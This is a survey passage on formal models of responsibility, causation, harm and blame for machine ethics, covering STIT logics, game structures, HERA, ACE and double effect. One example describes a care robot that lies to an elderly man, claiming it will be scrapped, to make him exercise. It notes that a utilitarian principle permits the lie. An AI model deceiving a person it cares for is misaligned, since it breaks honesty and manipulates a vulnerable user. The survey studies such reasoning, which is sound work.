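The best argument for STIT is that it can express, in one language, what several agents do, could have done and knew. Canavotto notes that other logics for interacting agents, such as Alternating-time Temporal Logic, represent what agents can do but fall short on what they actually do, which is central to judging responsibility.

A logic that combines ability with knowledge can make distinctions that a causal verdict cannot. Suppose a guard can stop a bomb by cutting one of two wires but does not know which. Let `K` mean "the guard knows that". Then `◇[guard] safe` is true, because one of the options guarantees safety, but `◇K[guard] safe` is false, because he has no option that he would know to be safe. A rule that blames people for disasters they could have prevented should use the second formula.

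Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add operators for knowledge (`K`), belief, intention (`I`) and obligation. They start from three questions about an outcome: who brought it about, whether that agent acted consciously, and whether the agent acted intentionally. Each question has a version for contributions and a version for omissions:

| | Contribution | Omission |
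|---|---|---|
| Causal | `[α]φ` | `φ ∧ ¬[α]¬φ` |
| Informational | `K[α]φ` | `φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ` |
| Motivational | `I[α]φ` | `φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ` |

They read the formula for causal omission as "φ was the case and α refrained from preventing it". But the formula is much weaker, because if φ is true, nobody can have seen to it that φ is false, so the second half follows from the first. This makes everyone causally responsible, by omission, for every fact, even facts they could not have prevented. Adding `◇[α]¬φ`, which means that α could have prevented φ, would solve the problem.

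Their treatment of blame largely avoids this problem because blame also requires an obligation. Each history has a moral value, and an agent ought to see to something if all the agent's best actions guarantee it. An agent who ought to have prevented an outcome therefore had at least one action that would have prevented it.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen then rank degrees of praise for an agent who does what it ought to do. The agent deserves the least praise if it does so neither knowingly nor intentionally, more if it does so intentionally but without knowing that it has succeeded, still more if it does so knowingly but not intentionally, and the most if it does so both knowingly and intentionally. They rank blame for failures in the same way. Knowledge thus counts for more than intention, so someone who knowingly lets a patient die without intending to is more blameworthy than someone who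 intends it but does not realise they are doing it.

### The power to prevent

A different tradition holds that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Naumov and Tao (2023) call this counterfactual responsibility, in contrast to responsibility for seeing to it that something happens. Researchers often study it with concurrent game structures. In each state of such a structure, every agent chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy specifies which move an agent makes after any sequence of states. On this approach, a group is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent that outcome.

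For the pond, this gives the opposite results from STIT. If Mia and Leo both pour, the tests come out as follows for each of them individually:

| | One barrel is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Yes only for the pair | Yes |
| NESS test | Yes | Yes |
| Sees to the death | Yes | No |
| Could have prevented it, whatever the other did | No | Yes |

In this table the power to prevent agrees with the but-for test, but the two can differ. Suppose one barrel is enough to kill the fish, and Mia pours while Leo keeps his barrel closed. The fish would have lived if she had not poured, so her pouring passes the but-for test. But she could not have guaranteed their survival, because Leo was free to pour. If responsibility requires a strategy that prevents the harm whatever others do, Mia is not responsible for the deaths, even though she alone killed the fish.

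Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, avoid this result by assuming that the other agents act as a causal model prescribes. They build a game from a structural equation model by separating the variables that agents control from those of the environment. Each agent moves after the agents whose variables its own variable depends on, and each move is an intervention on the agent's variable.

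In their example, a car with a distracted driver is heading for an obstacle. A detector sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. In the game, the driver and the detector move first, then the assistant. If the detector sends no signal and the others follow their equations, neither the driver nor the assistant brakes and the car crashes. The signal was therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome, and the detector had a strategy that would have led to a collision. Without the assumption that the others follow their equations, the detector would have had no such strategy, because the assistant is free in the game to brake without a signal.

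Kerkhove and colleagues claim that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome, under Halpern's definition, if and only if the group has a strategy for the opposite outcome when the other agents follow the model. This is straightforward for but-for causes but needs qualifying for preemption. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and hers arrives first, her throw is an actual cause of the bottle shattering, yet she has no strategy to save the bottle if Billy throws as the model prescribes. Her throw counts as a cause because Halpern's test changes it while holding fixed that Billy's rock misses, and Suzy cannot make his rock miss.

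### Joining cause and power

In 2026, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, instead kept cause and power apart and then combined them. They refine their earlier extension of achievement causes to simultaneous moves. To find out which moves mattered, they replace moves with "wait" and look for minimal sets that are still enough for the outcome. This gives one or more minimal causal chains. They then define three kinds of responsibility for a group:

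- Causal responsibility: every member made a contributing move in the same minimal chain.
- Passive strategic responsibility: the outcome occurred, but the group could have avoided it if everyone else had kept to their strategies.
- Combined responsibility: both of these conditions hold.

The main example is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter had not served it, the second killer would have. A guard could have stepped in but did nothing.

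| Group | Causal | Passive strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

The table separates the guard's failure to intervene from the waiter's contribution, which neither STIT nor a causal definition does by itself. The waiter is cleared because the second killer has a backup plan. Karimian and colleagues consider this result consistent with her being an innocent bystander, but it doesn't depend on her innocence. Without the backup plan, she could have prevented the attempt by not serving the drink, and she would have combined responsibility even if she knew nothing about the poison. A waiter who knew about the poison would also be cleared if the second killer had the plan. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility should take account of knowledge and intentions, and leave this to later work.

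Any group that contains a passively responsible group is also passively responsible, so Karimian and colleagues recommend looking at minimal groups. Their definition of combined responsibility does not require the group to be minimal. The first killer could have prevented the attempt by withholding his half of the poison, and both he and the waiter contributed to the same causal chain. They therefore have combined responsibility as a group, although the waiter has none by herself.

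The definition is too strict when either of two acts is enough to cause the outcome. In another of their examples, Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy needs only one, and her second throw lands together with his. There are two minimal causal chains, one with only Suzy's moves and one with only Billy's. Suppose each would have thrown regardless of what the other did. Each is causally responsible, but they could have saved the bottle only together, and no minimal chain contains moves by both. Nobody therefore has combined responsibility for the broken bottle, and a supervisor that relied on this notion would clear both, as the but-for test does.

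## How ethical principles are evaluated over a causal model

An agent that knows who contributed to an outcome still needs an ethical principle to decide what it may do. If a treatment would cure some patients and kill others, a doctor who gives it would cause both results, so the doctor needs a principle to decide whether to give it. Programs that apply such principles usually simulate each option and judge it before the agent acts.

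### Four modules and three treatments

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide this work among four modules:

1. The action model simulates each option and derives a trace of events and fluents.
2. The causal model works out which events in the trace are consequences of which.
3. The model of the Good rates events as good or bad and gives them weights.
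4. The model of the Right combines the causal links with the ratings and labels each action permissible or impermissible.

A programmer can replace one module without changing the others, as with their 2015 program. Sarmiento and colleagues call the framework that developed from this work ACE, for "action, causality, ethics".

The model of the Good can rate events by rights or by values. An event that involves people is bad in relation to a right if it violates the right, and good if it does not. An event is good in relation to a value if it displays the value, bad if it displays the opposite, and otherwise neither. To get a weight, the program multiplies the number of people involved by a weight for their group and a weight for the right or value. Here are two rules from the model of the Right:

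```
imp(actUti,A1) :- weightAct(A1,N1), weightAct(A2,N2), N1<N2.
imp(conduct,A) :- act(A), cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G)).
```

The `actUti` rule encodes act utilitarianism, making an action impermissible if another action's consequences have a greater total weight. The `conduct` rule is a professional code that bans killing. `cons(S,A,T,E)` means that event E is a consequence of action A, performed at time T in simulation S. With this predicate, the programmer does not have to list which actions kill. Any action the program cannot show to be impermissible is permissible.

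Berreby and colleagues test the framework on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a group of 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma is the treatment from their French article, in which 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. If the Good consists in being helpful, curing counts for it, killing counts against it, and leaving a patient unchanged counts for nothing. The net weights are then −5, 5 and 20, and the verdicts are:

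| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing purely harmful | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Benefits must cover costs | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Never kill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
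| Kant's formula | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, because the program counts all three treatments as instances of one rule, "give uncertain cures", whose total weight is 20. Double effect rejects Alpha because it kills more people than it cures, and rejects Gamma because the deaths are a means to some of the cures.

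Berreby and colleagues then change only the model of the Good, from helpfulness to the right to life. An unchanged patient now counts as a good result, because nobody has violated that patient's right to life. The weights become 60, 50 and 40, so act utilitarianism permits only Alpha, although it cures the fewest patients. By this measure, a sugar pill with no effect would score 100, higher than all three treatments.

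Their rule for Kant's formula is also very broad. It forbids any action with a consequence that involves someone and was not the action's aim. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would break the rule, because leaving that patient unchanged was not the aim.

### Causal agency models

The software library HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") applies several principles to structural equations instead of a trace. In Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, the equations form part of a causal agency model, which has six components:

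- A: the possible actions.
- C: the possible consequences.
- F: a structural equation for each consequence.
- I: what the agent intends by each action.
- u: a whole-number utility for each action and consequence.
- W: the options, each of which makes exactly one action true.

Every variable is either true or false, and the equations have no cycles. The notation `x ⇝ y` means that x is a but-for cause of y. When this holds, Lindner and colleagues call y a direct consequence of x, however many steps lie between them.

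The utilitarian principle permits an option if no other option has a higher total utility. The Pareto principle permits an option unless another one dominates it, which means that the other option keeps all its good consequences, adds no bad ones, and improves on it in at least one respect. Both principles use the equations to predict what will hold, but neither checks what the action caused. Double effect does. It permits an action a if five conditions hold:

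```
1. u(a) ≥ 0
2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. Some intended consequence has positive utility.
4. There are no consequences c and d such that
   c ⇝ d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.
5. The utilities of a's direct consequences add up to more than 0.
```

Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that wants an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if he does not:

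```
false_belief := lie
motivated    := false_belief
exercises    := motivated
healthy      := exercises
```

The false belief has utility −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. The utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids refraining. The Pareto principle permits both, since each option is better in one respect. Double effect forbids the lie under condition 4, because Mr Smith would not become healthy without the false belief. Lindner and colleagues think such disagreement is useful because a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a person. Their prototype, IMMANUEL, explains a verdict by naming the condition the action violates.

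HERA can also represent uncertainty about what people value. In one example, a robot can bake a cake or kill three people, but it does not know whether cakes are good or whether deaths are good. It therefore holds four models, one for each combination, with a probability of 0.25 each. When someone praises a cake, the probability that cakes are good rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The robot's confidence that it is permitted to bake rises by the same amount under the principle of double effect, but stays at 0.5 under the utilitarian principle, because killing might still be better. Confidence under the utilitarian principle rises to 0.8 only when the robot sees someone condemn a death.

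### Deriving the trolley verdicts

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas. Berreby and colleagues give it four conditions: the act is not bad in itself, the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a proportionately serious reason to allow the bad effect.

In the train model from 2015, the five workmen are on section 4 of the main track and one person is on section 3 of the side track. Suppose that the bridge crosses the main track at section 2. The automatic events then produce the following:

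| Time | Nobody acts | Agent throws the switch at time 0 | Agent pushes the onlooker at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train on main section 1 | Train on side section 0 | Train on main section 1, onlooker on main section 2 |
| 2 | Main section 2 | Side section 1 | Train hits the onlooker and stops |
| 3 | Main section 3 | Side section 2 | |
| 4 | Train hits the five | Train hits the one | |

In the event model, throwing the switch both causes the crash with the one person and prevents the crash with the five. The push causes the crash with the onlooker, and that crash prevents the crash with the five.

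| Condition of double effect | What the program must find | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | The action's own effects, without any chain | Passes | Passes |
| The agent intends only the good effect | The agent's aims | Passes | Passes only if using a harm does not count as intending it |
| The bad effect is not a means | Whether a bad event causes a good one or prevents another bad one | Passes | Fails |
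| There is a proportionate reason | Everything the action causes and prevents | Passes, five against one | Passes, five against one |

The condition on means therefore requires a causal relation between two effects of the action, as well as between the action and each effect. Berreby and colleagues use the same rule to cover intention, because they consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it. An agent who throws the switch out of hatred for the person on the side track would pass their test. HERA would forbid the action under condition 2 if the modeller included the death among the agent's intentions.

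The causal rules in the 2017 conference paper find only events that occur, so they miss the benefit of throwing the switch, which is that a crash does not occur. A program with only those rules would count one death and no benefit, and so classify throwing the switch as purely harmful. The French article's rule for chains that end in "prevents" is needed to count the avoided crash as a benefit.

In HERA the difference between the cases lies in one equation. For the switch, Lindner and colleagues make each group's death depend directly on the action. For the push, the five must depend on the collision:

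```
Switch:  one_dies     := switch
         five_die     := not switch

Push:    onlooker_hit := push
         five_die     := not onlooker_hit
```

The five still live if we intervene to save the one person on the side track, but they die if we intervene to stop the train from hitting the onlooker, so that collision was a means of saving them. The modeller supplies this difference directly, whereas the event model derives it from the layout of the track.

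But the verdict on the push depends on which event the model counts as bad. Suppose we add the equation `onlooker_dies := onlooker_hit` and give negative utility to the death instead of the collision. If we intervene to keep the onlooker alive after the collision, the train still stops and the five still live. The death is therefore not a means to saving them, and HERA's conditions permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes the onlooker can claim to have needed only the collision, not the death. The modeller can block this claim by counting the collision as bad, but that requires a judgement about which events are too close to separate.

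A change to the track can also reverse the verdict on throwing the switch. Suppose the side track curves back and rejoins the main track before the five. The train would then reach them unless the one person's body stopped it. The crash on the side track therefore prevents the crash into the five, and double effect forbids throwing the switch.

### Treating persons as ends

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) extends causal agency models to cover Kant's requirement that we never treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. The extended models replace utilities with a list of persons and a record of which actions and consequences affect each person, for better or worse. They also list the goals of each action.

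An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. There are two readings of treating a person as a means:

- Under Reading 1, the person is affected by the action, or by something it causes, and whatever affects them is a but-for cause of one of the goals.
- Under Reading 2, the person is affected by the action or by any of its direct consequences, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal.

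The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller, and that choice determines whether throwing the switch is permissible. Reading 1 permits it because the one person's death does not help to save the five. Reading 2 forbids it because the death affects someone who does not benefit from any goal. Both readings forbid the push if the model represents the collision as above. Reading 1 therefore gives the same verdicts as double effect in the two standard trolley cases, without adding up lives.

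The principle permits some harm, such as amputating Bob's leg so that he survives, because the amputation affects him negatively but its goal benefits him. It forbids suicide in Lindner and Bentzen's model because the act's only goal is Bob's death, and they hold that a goal that destroys him cannot affect him positively. This verdict depends on which goals the modeller lists. If the modeller added "Bob's pain ends" as a goal that benefits him, the same definition would permit suicide.

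Reading 1 can also forbid an action that harms nobody. Suppose someone hires a taxi solely to reach the airport. Paying the driver helps achieve this goal and affects the driver, but benefiting the driver isn't one of the passenger's goals. The passenger therefore treats the driver merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen add a requirement to maximise the number of persons treated as ends, to cover Kant's wider duties towards others. This requirement would favour a passenger who also cared about the driver's income.

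### Proving that an action satisfies double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. The formula `I(a, t, φ)` means that agent a intends φ at time t. A theorem prover then checks four groups of conditions:

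- The action is not forbidden.
- Its net utility up to a time horizon is greater than a chosen positive threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

A proposed fifth condition is that the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action. The formal version omits it because it needs counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute.

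Their test for means removes from the agent's knowledge every statement that mentions an entity involved in the bad effect, instead of using an intervention, and then checks whether the good effect still occurs. If the bad effect is "the onlooker is dead", the test removes the onlooker. The train then runs on to the five, so the death was a means to saving them. If the test removes the person on the side track, diverting the train still saves the five, so that death was a side effect. This test avoids the problem of closeness because removing the onlooker removes the collision along with the death.

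This test has a different weakness. If the modeller describes the bad effect of the push as "the train hits the onlooker", the test removes the train as well as the onlooker. The five survive if there is no train, so the test no longer identifies the collision as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is far from perfect and becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same objects.

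They also discuss the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for actions that most people accept even though harm is a means to their good effect. The doctrine allows such actions as long as the agent does not intend the harm. It could permit pulling the switch in the case where the side track rejoins the main one. To apply it, an agent would need to distinguish using a harm from intending it, but Berreby and colleagues treat the two as the same.

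Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that logic programs like Berreby and colleagues' aren't expressive enough for beliefs and intentions. A robot may know that the onlooker is on the bridge without knowing that the mayor is, even if the onlooker is the mayor. A logic that lets us swap two names for the same person would let us wrongly infer that the robot knows the mayor is there. In reply, Berreby and colleagues point out that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus defines double effect by what the prover can prove, which the calculus cannot express in its own language. An agent therefore cannot reason about whether an action satisfies the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede this. For example, they say, one agent cannot know that another knows that an action is permissible.

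Their conditions can also be layered on top of an existing system, including a neural network, if the system exposes the quantities in the conditions. The later paper *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that the calculus has also been used to model virtue ethics and weakness of will, and outlines an algorithm to automate part of the proofs.

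### From single acts to plans

In their 2017 rules, Berreby and colleagues assume that each simulation contains one action. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) extends the assessment to plans with several actions. A plan can be impermissible even if none of its steps is a but-for cause of harm. Suppose a robot opens two valves, either of which would flood a cellar on its own. Removing one step from the plan would not prevent the flood, so neither step is a but-for cause of it.

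In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore test sets of actions as well as single ones. Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan is impermissible if its final state contains a harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out one or more actions. In the two-valve example, leaving out both steps would keep the cellar dry, so the plan is impermissible. The number of sets doubles with each added action, so checking them takes a lot of computation.

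When applied to a plan, a ban on intrinsically bad acts covers each step separately. The utilitarian principle compares the plan's final state with the other states the agent could have reached. For double effect, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel remove a harmful fact from the effects of the plan's actions and count the harm as a means if the plan then fails to reach its goal.

Under these principles, only the final state matters, so a harm that the agent repairs before the end does not count. This seems right when a robot breaks a window during a rescue and then replaces it, but wrong when a robot causes an hour of severe pain that stops before the plan ends. To count the pain, the modeller has to add a lasting fluent such as "the patient has suffered".

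### Harm compared with what?

Most of these principles take it as given which consequences are bad. Two groups have tried to define harm itself in causal terms. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is the person's utility, the harm in a single case is:

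```
harm = max(0, U(under the default action) − U(actual))
```

Benefit is defined in the same way as harm, but with the two utilities swapped. When the default outcome is uncertain, both are averaged over what it might have been, given what actually happened.

In their example, half the patients with a disease recover without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that doctors cannot foresee. With the mild drug, half of the 40% whom it does not help recover anyway, so both drugs give a survival rate of 80%. Suppose the allergy has nothing to do with who would have recovered untreated. Out of 100 patients we then get:

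| | Mild drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefited) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harmed) | 0 | 10 |
| Benefited minus harmed | 30 | 30 |

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the drugs, because expected utility depends only on the difference between benefit and harm. Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the agent's expected utility. If survival is worth 1 and the multiple is 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the strong drug 0.7.

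To obtain these harm figures, the agent needs a causal model of how each drug works on the same patient, because survival rates alone don't determine them. A trial that recorded only who survived would show the same improvement, from 50% to 80%, for both drugs. That result is compatible with any number of harmed patients from 0 to 20 in 100.

The main objection is that the amount of harm counted depends on the choice of default action, even when the patients and drugs are the same. With no treatment as the default, withholding the mild drug harms nobody by definition, and the strong drug harms 10 patients in 100. If doctors normally give the mild drug, one could use that as the default instead. Withholding it then harms 30 patients in 100. The strong drug harms 16 in 100 if the allergy is unrelated to how patients respond to the mild drug.

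Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Comparing an outcome with a default helps distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Ann decides not to give Ben £100, he is worse off than if she had given it, but no worse off than he could normally expect, so she has not harmed him. If a lifeguard lets a swimmer drown, the default is presumably that the swimmer lives, so the lifeguard's omission is a harm.

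Someone still has to choose the default. For a patient whose disease is fatal without treatment, survival may be too much to expect. But if the default is that the patient dies, a doctor who kills the patient with an allergenic drug has not caused harm under the definition, because the outcome is no worse than the default.

### The same principle with a different definition of cause

Beckers and colleagues also use Halpern's 2015 definition of cause instead of the but-for test. Another example from Lindner and colleagues shows how much can depend on this. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard. If the crew throw the biggest man into the sea, he dies and the other three live:

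```
boat_sinks   := not throw
big_man_dies := throw or boat_sinks
others_die   := boat_sinks
```

Suppose the crew follow a rule that forbids any action that causes a death. By the but-for test, throwing the man overboard does not cause his death, because he would have drowned with the others, so the rule permits it. Halpern's 2015 definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the boat did not sink. If we then remove the throw, the man lives, so the throw caused his death and the rule forbids it. The NESS test gives the same result, since being thrown into the sea was sufficient for his death. The verdict thus depends on the definition of causation, even though the equations and the rule stay the same. Refraining is permissible in every case, because HERA models it as an action without consequences, so a crew that used Halpern's more discerning definition would have to let all four people die.

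Whether the throw counts as harm likewise depends on the definition used. Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action. If the default is refraining, the throw does not harm the man, because he dies either way. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the throw harms him if the default is that he lives.

Double effect permits the throw on either view of causation, because the other three survive when the boat stays afloat, whether or not the man in the sea dies. But the definition of cause can change a verdict of double effect too. Suppose an agent on the footbridge pushes two onlookers at once, and either body would be enough to stop the train:

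```
first_hit  := push_both
second_hit := push_both
five_die   := not (first_hit or second_hit)
```

If we intervene so that the train misses either onlooker, it still hits the other, and the five survive. Neither collision is therefore a but-for cause of the rescue, so neither counts as a means under condition 4. Each death has utility −1 and saving the five has utility 5, so the total is 3 and condition 5 holds. HERA's definition therefore permits pushing two people, although it forbids pushing one.

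Under the NESS test, each collision is a cause of the rescue, so condition 4 forbids the push. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the two collisions together are a cause, so condition 4 forbids the push only if it also covers parts of causes. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge the same limitation in their Kantian models. In their example, an agent shoots a man already dying of poison, and by their definition the shot does not cause his death.

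## Belief, intention and probability in judgements of blame

If a train hits a car that has crossed the line illegally and someone dies, the train driver helped to cause the death but is not to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) uses this case to show that responsibility requires more than causation. On Beckers's account, agents are responsible for an outcome if they had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and they believed they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He assumes that current AI systems have control whenever their program runs correctly. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes psychological theories of attribution, in which people also ask whether the agent intended the outcome and acted freely. If the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and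 was able to.

A purely causal model leaves most of this out. In such a model, Karimian and colleagues' waiter is responsible for the attempted murder whether or not she knew about the poison. Logics of agency can add operators for knowledge and intention, while structural equation models can add probabilities and utilities.

### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from what the agent believed before acting. The agent may be unsure which equations are correct and what the actual setting is, so they use a probability distribution over pairs of a model and a setting. A utility function rates each complete course of events. To find the probability that an action leads to a harm φ, we add up the probabilities of all the pairs in which it does. What matters for blame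 is how much lower this probability would have been under an alternative action a′:

```
δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a] φ) − Pr([A ← a′] φ))
```

In their example, six people die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 1 = 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

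This degree falls if the alternative would have cost the agent more. If c(a) is the cost of an action, the full definition is:

```
db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N
```

Suppose the agent would lose 3 units of utility by pulling the lever, because doing so would injure its hand, and would lose nothing by doing nothing. If N is 10, the agent's degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death is 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56. If N is 100, it is 0.8 × 97/100 = 0.776. The modeller can choose any N greater than the loss from every alternative, so the formula does not settle how much an agent ought to sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the loss may be close to N and Bob's blameworthiness close to 0. When there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any of them.

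This measure of blameworthiness does not depend on what actually happened. A driver who speeds through a village and hits nobody has the same degree of blameworthiness for killing a pedestrian as an equally reckless driver who kills one, although only the second driver caused a death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility because they consider it unclear how to combine them.

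How much blame an agent gets depends on whose probabilities we use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug may believe that it is safe. If we use their own probabilities, both are nearly blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern suggests that an agent's actual beliefs are relevant to intent, while the beliefs the agent should have had may be more appropriate for liability. The formula works with either set of probabilities, so someone outside the model has to decide what the agent should have known.

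### When the harm was certain anyway

If a member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, that member's own shot makes no difference to the probability that the prisoner dies, so the member's blameworthiness for the death is 0 by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. If every member has the same belief, nobody is blameworthy, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones is a cause of the death under Halpern's definition, but his blameworthiness is 0 if Black was certain to succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that any doubt about Black's success makes Jones blameworthy to some degree. Each member of a firing squad would still get very little blame,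 since each has good reason to expect the others to shoot. For groups, they suggest assessing the members together as a single agent. A fishing fleet that causes a fish stock to collapse could have prevented the collapse by acting jointly, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. They leave open how to divide the blame among the fishermen.

Beckers changes the measure for individuals instead. One could ask whether the agent minimised the probability of *causing* the harm, as Braham and van Hees do in an earlier account, but he shows that this goes wrong by itself. Suppose two assassins each control a switch on a bomb with three detonators:

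- One detonator fires if only the first assassin's switch is on.
- Another fires if only the second assassin's switch is on.
- The last fires whenever the first assassin's switch is on.

The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on.

| Second assassin's switch | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0.4 |
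| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns his switch on, he causes the explosion only when the other switch is off. If he leaves it off when the other is on, that also counts as a cause, because it helps one of two detonators to fire. He can therefore minimise his chance of causing the explosion by making the explosion certain.

Beckers gives priority to the probability of the harm. An agent who caused the harm is responsible if some alternative would have made the harm less likely, or if an alternative would have left the harm equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The second assassin is responsible under the first clause, and each member of the firing squad under the second. To calculate a degree of responsibility, Beckers takes the difference in the probability of the harm and adds the difference in the probability that the agent causes it, multiplied by a weight α. If the squad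 fires together, each member's degree is 0 + α × 1 = α, so it depends entirely on the weight the modeller chooses.

### Would the agent still act?

An agent who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, for the death of the one person on the side track. They think intention makes the act seem acceptable. In HERA, the modeller has to list the agent's intentions before the program can apply double effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead derive intentions from the agent's utilities by asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were fixed.

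Suppose each death has a utility of −1 and the effort of pulling the lever −0.1. Pulling the lever then has a utility of −1.1. Now fix one outcome at the value that pulling the lever would give it, and calculate the utility of not pulling:

| Outcome fixed | Utility of not pulling | Does the agent still have a reason to pull? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | Yes |
| The five live | 0 | No |
| The one person dies | −6 | Yes |

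The agent therefore intended to affect whether the five died, but not whether the one died. To intend a particular outcome, the agent must also regard it as possible and as the best value the variable could take. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation intended to affect whether the patient survived, but did not intend the death.

An agent can have several reasons for one action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and values each death at 50. If only one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The definition therefore lets us fix several outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would remove the reason to act. Fixing both deaths removes Louis's reason, so he intended both.

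The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both effects if the alternative was having no job, but only the second if it was a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. Similarly, an act at gunpoint counts as intended if the modeller includes refusal among the options, and as unintended if the act is the only option. The choice of variables matters too, which raises the problem of closeness again. If the side track loops back and the body of the man on it stops the train, the agent intends the death in a model that has no separate variable for the collision, but only the collision in a model that has one.

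Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black's backup plan is certain to succeed. If Jones is also certain that the plan would succeed, their own test does not support this conclusion, because holding fixed a death that would happen anyway does not change his reasons.

### Intention in causal influence models

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the test using structural causal influence models, which are structural equation models whose variables include decisions and utilities. The agent chooses a policy, which determines its decision from what it observes. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if some alternative policy would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed. As before, we may need to guarantee several outcomes together, but no more than necessary.

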